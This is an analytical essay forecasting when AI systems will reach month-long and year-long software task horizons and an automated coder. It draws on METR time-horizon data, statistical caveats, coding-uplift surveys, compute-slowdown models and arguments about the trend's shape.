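Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers a partial check. He estimates horizons on METR's scale from an index of general AI capability, to argue that they greatly exceed what AI achieves in real work. His 80% estimate for OpenAI is 33 times an internal figure that Faisal gives as 16 minutes, or almost nine hours. That supports the smaller ratio if the estimate refers to a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Naam's figure for the most capable model available on September 1 is much higher, at 26.7 hours.

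| Basis for the 80% horizon | 80% horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 63 minutes | 7.3 | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours ÷ 14 | 2.9 hours | 5.9 | June 2028 | February 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours ÷ 5 | 8 hours | 4.4 | January 2028 | April 2029 |
| Naam's frontier estimate, September 2026 | 26.7 hours | 2.6 | June 2027 | March 2028 |

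The last row deserves the least weight. Its 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would be two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's newest tasks, but a model's 50% horizon is usually five times its 80% horizon. Even if another model was ahead in September, its 50% horizon would have to be over 130 hours to keep that ratio, and nothing in the accounts of METR's update suggests a figure that high.

In the first three rows, the 80% date falls in the first half of 2028 at the current pace, 9 to 14 months after the 50% date. This assumes that the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon stops growing. If it really rose from about 5 to 14 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon, and a further rise would delay the 80% date further.

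### How the 2025 range has held up

The range of late 2028 to early 2031 for a month-long 50% horizon now looks too late. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 5 hours in September 2026. The measured horizon is about 40 hours, nearly eight times as long, and the old trend would not have reached it until May 2028. Two more doublings would bring the horizon to a month. For that to take until late 2028, each doubling would have to last about a year, more than three times as long as recent ones. For it to take until early 2031, each would have to last more than two years.

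People who knew about the acceleration also forecast too little progress. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at around 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached that level months before the year ended.

The 2025 analysis measured the existing trend reasonably well. METR's revised suite gave the same doubling time for the whole period, and the random perturbations were a fair test of noise in the data. The forecast went wrong because the growth rate changed, and perturbing past data cannot show how likely such a change is. Extrapolating from the current 3.6-month doubling time carries the same risk that the rate will change, though over two doublings instead of seven or eight.

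Research feedback probably explains some of the faster growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The spring 2027 date therefore includes some feedback. The seven-month rate is closer to a baseline without feedback, because METR fitted it mostly to models built with little AI help. Extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra's horizon at that rate gives November 2027, but this date also includes some feedback, because AI helped to build GPT-6 Astra.

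## What a month-long task horizon does and does not show

At the current pace, AI systems will succeed at half of METR's month-long software tasks around April 2027. Errors in METR's horizon estimates could move that date several months in either direction. A bigger problem for forecasters is that AI could reach a month-long horizon and still be far from replacing programmers, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and succeeding half the time is not enough.

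### How much the statistics matter

METR examined its own statistical choices in March 2026, just after correcting a mistake. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Most of the tests used Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of about 12 hours was the closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

One weakness is the curve METR fits. Its formula implies that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute. Models occasionally do fail such tasks, so the fitted curve is shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed how large the effect can be by recalculating the horizons as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Other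 reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

This affects the forecast for a month-long 80% horizon. The forecast date is January 2028 if the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, and June 2028 if it is 14 times as long, as in METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the short tasks as passes brings that model's ratio below five, so a few failures on easy tasks probably explain much of the higher ratio, and January 2028 is the better estimate. METR (2026) had already warned in January that the curve has too few parameters to fit both horizons separately. As a result, a model can get better at tasks it usually fails and end up with a lower 80% horizon.

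Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, so the strongest models' horizons are probably too high. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the data, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested lowering the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

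METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of this, often a factor of two in either direction. Using only the tasks METR has kept private would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of that difference comes from five public machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and the model seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems in general.

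In November 2026 ErnestScribbler looked more closely at the human completion times. METR treats each task's average time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these averages widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

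A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at the current pace:

log2(2.3) × 3.6 months = 4.3 months

If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 17 hours instead of 40, the date for month-long tasks moves from April 2027 to about the end of August 2027. If it is 92 hours, the date moves to December 2026. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by less than a month.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the one-month date at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
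|---|---|---|---|
| Different success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.2 months later | up to 4.3 months later |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower | 2.7 months later | 5.2 months later |
| Correction for noisy human times | about 30% lower | 1.9 months later | 3.6 months later |
| Failed human attempts included | 28% to 47% higher | 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier | 2.5 to 3.9 months earlier |
| Different selection of tasks | 2x either way | 3.6 months either way | 7.0 months either way |
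| Systematic error in human times | 2.3x either way | 4.3 months either way | 8.4 months either way |

These effects come from earlier models and the January task suite, so they are only a rough guide to GPT-6 Astra. Adding them up would also be wrong. For example, once METR corrected for noise, the choice of curve made little difference, and four versions of the analysis gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

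The estimated doubling time could be too long if METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then understate the length of the longest tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### Equal multiples are not equally hard

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, used the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks to test whether every doubling of task length requires the same gain in ability. They fitted a flexible curve, the same one for all the AIs, to how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

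Difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises in close to a straight line. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures.

Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, typically from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the fits are nearly the same, so the finding barely changes the starting point for a forecast made now. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of rising ability, even where the conversion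 into human time is unreliable.

The same study is less reassuring about longer tasks. None of its 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones would follow the same line. Between a week and a month, each doubling in task length could require an unusually small or large gain in ability. If it requires twice the usual gain, the one-month date moves from April to late 2027. METR's November suite includes longer tasks, but the human times for them are mostly estimates, so it can't yet settle the question.

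Running the models more often on the same tasks would not make the horizon estimates much more precise either. If a model's repeated runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were, so extra runs add little information, and greater precision requires more tasks.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR scores its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness found in real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. A typical task has a clearly defined goal, needs little outside context, and comes with a program that checks the answer. A month of real work usually involves other people, but the tasks in the January suite are self-contained and require no interaction with anyone.

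The human times also come from people who are new to each task. METR found that insiders were 5 to 18 times faster on its own code. If that held everywhere, insiders would finish a month-long task on METR's scale in 9 to 33 hours. The gap should be smaller for METR's test tasks, because they need little context, but an AI company would compare AI with programmers who already know its code.

AI companies' internal measurements suggest a larger gap. Naam found that benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as internal horizons at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. At the OpenAI ratio, an AI that could do 80% of month-long benchmark tasks could do 80% of real research tasks only if they were about five hours long. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. That factor is rough, but even a factor of ten would amount to a year. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal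 horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

Outside software, how long a task takes a person may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A one-month horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of when AI could do a month of work in most other occupations.

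### Tasks that call for judgement

A program that can score a task can also reward a model during training, so developers can train models directly on the kind of work METR measures. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder, because nobody can quickly tell whether the choice was good. If progress comes mainly from training on checkable work, horizons will grow faster on checkable tasks than on other tasks.

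For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues also gave models judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These models had coding horizons of about a week, so their score of zero is striking. But the score doesn't show how fast their designs are improving. The designs could have improved a great deal over the past year without any becoming useful to specialists, and a small further improvement might then make several useful at once. METR's staff are also demanding judges, because they specialise in designing evaluations.

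The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that are more favourable to AI. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. But P-Zero's tasks have verifiable answers, so a model could do well on them and still be poor at the open-ended work that METR tested.

### From a month to an automated coder

An automated coder has to cover the full range of coding work, including the tasks it does worst. An AI with a 50% horizon of one month would fail half of its month-long tasks, and the company using it would still need people to identify the failures. Some much shorter tasks, such as changing software that handles payments, need near-perfect reliability.

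No formula converts a task horizon into programmers' speedup. METR says the conversion would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand when an AI with a given horizon helps them with a task of a given length. Measuring those times would require detailed records, such as screen recordings. Doubling the horizon might halve the number of times a person has to step in, but the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

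Forecasters have had to guess the horizon an automated coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, originally required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human three years. In early 2026 he lowered the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's does, an AI that met the one-year requirement would complete about 97% of month-long tasks.

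Going from a working month to a working year takes 3.6 doublings. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026 and sets the 80% horizon at a fifth of that.

| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One month at 80% | 4.4 | January 2028 | April 2029 |
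| One year at 80% | 8.0 | February 2029 | May 2031 |
| Three years at 80% | 9.5 | July 2029 | April 2032 |

If Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is right, the automated coder arrives almost two years after the month-long 50% horizon at the current pace. His revision of the requirement from three years to one brings that date forward by about six months at the current pace and by 11 months at the slower one. He based the revision on how impressive one model seemed, and no experiment could have shown whether one year or three was closer.

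A required time horizon as long as a year presumably already allows for some of the gap between benchmark tasks and real work, so applying the full factor of 33 from Naam's comparison would count part of that gap twice. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. If none does, extending the trend cannot give a date for one, even with accurate measurements.

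### Extending coding uplift instead

The project now prefers to extend the coding uplift that AI gives programmers. Uplift is 1 when AI makes no difference, so the project extends uplift minus 1, the gain from using AI, and assumes that it grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the doubling time of the gain, then

months to arrival = d × log2((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

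Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x at the time of the forecast in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings:

5 × log2(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

On this path, uplift reaches 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20. It passes 20x in spring 2028, almost a year before the 80% horizon would reach one year if it kept growing at its current pace.

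Like the dates from recent time horizons, spring 2028 is an imperfect baseline date, because the measured growth already includes some research feedback.

Using uplift avoids deciding which horizon an automated coder needs. The uplift target follows more directly from the milestone's definition, and errors in it matter less. Using the median of 32x from the project's full model instead of 20x would add only three and a half months. Uplift also reflects real work at the companies that matter, including unclear instructions, unfamiliar code and the time people spend checking AI's work. The project expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but thinks this matters much less for uplift than for time horizons.

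Reliable inputs are harder to get. The growth rate comes from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the long-term capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly because two other researchers thought uplift was growing more slowly. Each month added to the doubling time delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by more than four months.

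The two surveys are also hard to compare. The first figure is a median among employees chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. Employees were estimating how much slower they would have been without AI that their own company makes. The project accepts that they probably exaggerate, but argues that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration had increased. But even a small fixed error changes the result, because the first figure is so close to 1. The uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months if the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5x, and 1.4 months if it was 1.1x.

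Estimates of the level differ even more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because a METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks those results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The next table shows the wait from mid-2026 to reach a target of 20x.

| Uplift in mid-2026 | Basis | Wait if the gain doubles every 3.5 months | Wait if it doubles every 5 months |
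|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's study | 31 months | 44 months |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's study | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4x | Anthropic survey, April 2026 | 9 months | 13 months |

The answers range from spring 2027 to early 2030. The uplift method therefore gives a clearer target than the time-horizon method, but its starting point is much less certain. Its results also agree with those from horizons and revenue, but this agreement is less independent than it looks because Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift parameters.

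A third member of the group suggests that poor judgement and unreliable behaviour could become the bottleneck. These problems already limit uplift, so the past trend partly accounts for them. But if judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, they will limit uplift more and more, and growth will fall below the trend. METR's judgement tasks give this objection some support.

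Evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that 2x is now too low an estimate of coding uplift, at least at Anthropic. METR found that progress there had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and Mowshowitz gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times. AI speeds up research as a whole by less than it speeds up coding, so coding uplift there is probably above 2x. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this in detail.

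Experiments could eventually replace the surveys. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

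The pilot measures the improvement from one AI to the next, so calculating how fast uplift is growing also requires knowing the starting uplift. If people with Claude Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would be 3.6 times as fast. The gain in speed would have grown from 100% to 260%, or about 1.4 doublings, in less than ten months, so its doubling time would be at most about seven months. If the starting uplift was only 1.2x, the same result would imply a doubling time of at most four months. Adding a group that works without AI would show which starting uplift is closer, but only for optimisation problems, at which AI is already unusually good.

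## Slower compute growth and changes in the trend's shape

Extending the time-horizon trend to a future date assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing at the same rate. Companies could run short of chips, power or money, which would flatten the trend. The trend could also steepen, even without research feedback, if each doubling of task length gets easier. Either change could move the date for an automated coder by years, but would have little effect on the date for month-long tasks at a 50% success rate, which is only about two doublings away.

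### Compute growth and horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues built a small model in 2025 to estimate the effect of a compute slowdown. The time horizon depends on effective compute, C × A. Algorithmic efficiency A improves as companies spend compute E on experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. This takes only months at recent rates of compute growth. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

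growth rate of the time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Compute enters twice, through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve algorithms. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the orders of magnitude of compute added each year also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

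One test of whether ε is constant used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single value of ε explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models whose size and training data were out of balance. That value was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models.

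The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They imply that compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than on the simple trend. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of their doublings come after the slowdown. A delay from 2029 to 2033 implies that growth falls to very roughly a quarter of its earlier rate.

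In a version that allows for the possible flattening at the top, week-long tasks arrive seven years later than on the simple trend, instead of two. That version was much too pessimistic, because GPT-6 Astra could do such tasks in September 2026, ahead of even the simple trend.

### What a slowdown in 2028 would delay now

Horizons have grown so quickly since 2025 that a slowdown in 2028 would probably come too late to delay the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours, with an 80% horizon a fifth as long, and assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months until January 2028.

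| Target | No slowdown | Growth rate halves | Growth rate falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | April 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| One month at 80% | January 2028 | January 2028 | February 2028 |
| One year at 80% | February 2029 | March 2030 | May 2032 |
| Three years at 80% | July 2029 | February 2031 | April 2034 |

AI meets Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder (a one-year time horizon at 80% reliability) 13 months later in the milder slowdown and more than three years later in the more severe one.

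Other forecasters also expect compute growth to slow, though less sharply. METR's simpler model assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x in 2030, declining gradually to 1.25x by 2058. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, the 2030 rate is still almost three quarters of the earlier rate, and growth doesn't fall to a quarter of it until the late 2050s. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow horizon growth somewhat, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

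There is little sign that the slowdown due in 2028 has come early, though spending and chip supply in late 2026 cannot confirm it or rule it out. Anthropic's revenue, which helps pay for compute, was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at the company and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both facts are weak evidence about 2028, when the limit could be the supply of chips or electricity rather than money.

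METR's assessment also casts doubt on Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 model, in which only faster compute growth can cause a lasting acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version with human researchers, in which halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%, but they left out AI labour. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. Leaving out AI labour is appropriate for a baseline, but it means the model probably overstates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI in practice.

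### Reinforcement learning and the faster trend

Since 2024, horizons have grown about twice as fast as before. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could scale up this training quickly because it used only a fraction of their training compute. Once it takes up a large share of that compute, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. The commentary therefore predicted that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

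If the doubling time for horizons falls from seven months to 3.5 for two years, horizons end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. Even if growth then returns to its old rate, every later milestone arrives about two years sooner.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the link to reinforcement learning. It compares how well eight kinds of curve predict later results on four measures of ability. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This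 fits the explanation, because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test. But reasoning models arrived along with heavier use of compute for answering questions, and the analysis cannot separate the effect of this compute from that of reinforcement learning.

Scaling up reinforcement learning did not produce sudden leaps. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that it could push the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours that month. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, and leading models passed through that range at about the time the trend steepened. Part of the faster trend may therefore come from the measuring scale, but this cannot explain why growth stayed fast once horizons reached several hours.

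The predicted slowdown has not appeared in the 2026 measurements. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. METR's figure in November was 3.6 months.

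The gain from reinforcement learning may nevertheless have faded, with AI assistance taking its place. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone makes progress there 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. If the same were true of the whole frontier, the doubling time without AI's help would be

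3.6 months × 1.7 = 6.1 months

which is not far from the old seven.

This calculation is only suggestive, because it applies an estimate for one company to a trend across several. Estimates of Anthropic's total acceleration range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Still, the doubling time could stay steady even if its causes changed, and a forecast without research feedback should perhaps use a rate closer to the old one.

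*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a 2026 position paper, fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and concludes that growth has already passed the curve's inflection point. A standard S-curve levels off at twice its height at that point, so if the curve describes the horizon itself, the horizon could at most double afterward. It rose from about 5 hours at the start of 2026 to about 40 in September, which is three doublings, so an inflection point before 2026 now looks very unlikely.

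### An AI with no finite horizon

The argument for a steepening trend is that very long projects mostly require the same skills, so at some point the horizon should jump to infinity. The AI would then outperform people at tasks of every length. It would be odd for an AI that could reliably do any task that takes a person ten years to still need four more doublings, and perhaps another year or two of progress, to manage tasks of 160 years.

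*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, expressed this argument as a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

That date does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. A model with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The choice of 10% therefore matters more than the measured horizon, yet the original forecast used it as an exact value and gave little evidence for it. Defenders of the forecast can reasonably say that the curve is only an approximation for a few years, but it then needs evidence from those years.

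It is also unclear whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. The scenario's forecasters suggested that going from one week to one year might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, because few new skills are needed. For AI, doublings could plausibly get harder instead, because records of year-long projects are much scarcer than worked examples of short tasks. METR's January suite has no tasks long enough to settle the question.

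Another objection is that METR's measure uses a fixed success rate. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite 80% horizon. The infinite horizon in the argument is a comparison with people, which *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures directly by finding the longest tasks at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human participants. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

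This measure behaves as the argument predicts, but it is extremely sensitive to how well people perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is equivalent to several million years of full-time work. The estimate drops to 36 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. The projected date for AI to match people moves much less, from early to late 2026. But matching METR's participants on tidy software tasks is much easier than replacing a company's programmers.

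### What the data can distinguish

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trend shapes to METR's January data, with a separate difficulty for each task, and all four fit about equally well. One levels off and almost never reaches a time horizon of one month. The table gives the average dates for the other three. The 125-year target stands in for a very demanding definition of an automated coder.

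| Shape of the trend | One month at 50% | 125 years at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential, quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law, which came out superexponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |

METR's own doubling time for that period gives September 2027 for the one-month target, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the dates. These differences grow from 10 months for the nearer target to over two and a half years for the further one. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the initial guess for that date.

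A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour an exponential or slightly superexponential curve. After the older results were added to the analysis, the shapes still fitted about equally well. Epoch AI's comparison also included a curve with a finite end date. Two straight lines did best overall for METR's horizons and the other two measures that sped up, though several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures. There is good evidence that growth sped up around 2024, but much less evidence that it keeps speeding up.

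The 2026 results allow another rough check of whether doubling times are shrinking. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, or 3.7 months per doubling. It then rose to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in about ten months, or 3.4 months per doubling. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the second figure should be about 2.8 months. The measured value is closer to a constant rate, but the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon alone is large enough to hide the difference.

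### How far the assumption moves the date

Arrival dates in the AI Futures Model depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's parameters from December 2025, the automated coder arrives in 2029 if horizon growth is superexponential and in 2034 if it is exponential. METR's Thomas Kwa found a much wider span, from 2028 to 2049, when he varied how quickly doublings become easier or harder. All of these runs include research feedback, so they do not give baseline dates, and the gaps between them do not measure the effect of feedback.

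In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that disagreement over the trend's shape can lead to "vastly different predictions", which was one of their reasons for adding forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue. METR's simpler model avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons.

Now that growth is faster, the trend's shape matters less for nearer targets. Kokotajlo found that a doubling time of about four months moved his date under exponential growth from 2034 to 2030, only a year after his date under superexponential growth. The next table makes a similar comparison without modelling feedback, starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizons and a first doubling time of 3.6 months.

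| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | April 2027 | April 2027 | under a month |
| One month at 80% | January 2028 | October 2027 | 2.5 months |
| One year at 80% | February 2029 | May 2028 | 8 months |
| 125 years at 80% | March 2031 | January 2029 | 25 months |

For a one-year requirement, halving compute growth in 2028 would delay the arrival date by 13 months, which now matters more than the disagreement over the trend's shape. The slowdown would have less effect on the steeper curve, because more of the doublings would be complete before it began.

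## Dates from the same model with and without feedback

Cotra's 2020 report, which leaves out research feedback, gave 2050 for transformative AI. The *AI 2027* scenario, which includes it, has AI able to replace a company's programmers in 2027. Feedback accounts for only part of the 23-year difference. AI that can replace programmers should arrive before AI that transforms the economy, and the two forecasts also use different inputs. With measured growth rates instead of Cotra's, her medium-horizon anchor gives a date between 2031 and 2036 instead of the mid-2040s, still without feedback. The scenario's forecasters also wrote five years later, when language models could already do some programming.

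To measure how much automated-research feedback shifts a model's arrival date, forecasters have to run the model twice with the same milestone and inputs, once with feedback and once without. They have published few such pairs. In the available pairs, some of them calculated below from published equations, the shift ranges from less than a year to about seven years.

### Davidson's ten years

In Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, against 2053 in Cotra's framework, which lacks automated research. Both dates use the same distribution of training requirements. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the whole ten years to AI improving itself, but Davidson's own breakdown includes two other changes:

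| Change to Cotra's framework | Years earlier |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up progress before it can do everything | about 6 |
| Spending on the largest training run grows faster | about 2 |
| Developers make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think for longer | about 5 |

The three add up to more than ten years because the model also includes changes that delay the date. Research feedback accounts for only part of the six years, because early AI systems in the model speed up research and also raise GDP, which leaves more money for chips.

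Accounts of Davidson's result give different dates. The 2043 figure is the median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, while a single run with his best guesses gives 2044. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version, gives a median of 2045. Crox and the AI Futures Project both put the original forecast at 2040. These differences probably come from the model versions and settings used. They matter because subtracting 2040 from 2053 would give 13 years, more than twice Davidson's estimate for AI's contribution.

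A cleaner comparison is the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, which automation cuts from about 12 years to about 5. In the best-guess run, AI reaches 100% in 2044, so it reaches 20% around 2039. If automation has little effect before 2039, the same run without it would reach 100% in about 2051. Feedback would therefore bring the date forward by about seven years, close to the six in Davidson's breakdown.

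The size of the effect depends on how much research speeds up as AI takes over tasks. If AI can do a fraction *a* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by 1/(1 − *a*). AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did. On Davidson's central assumption about how much the remaining human tasks limit total output, this raises the gain to at most 1/(1 − *a*)^3. Automating half the tasks speeds up research by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by a factor of 4 to 64.

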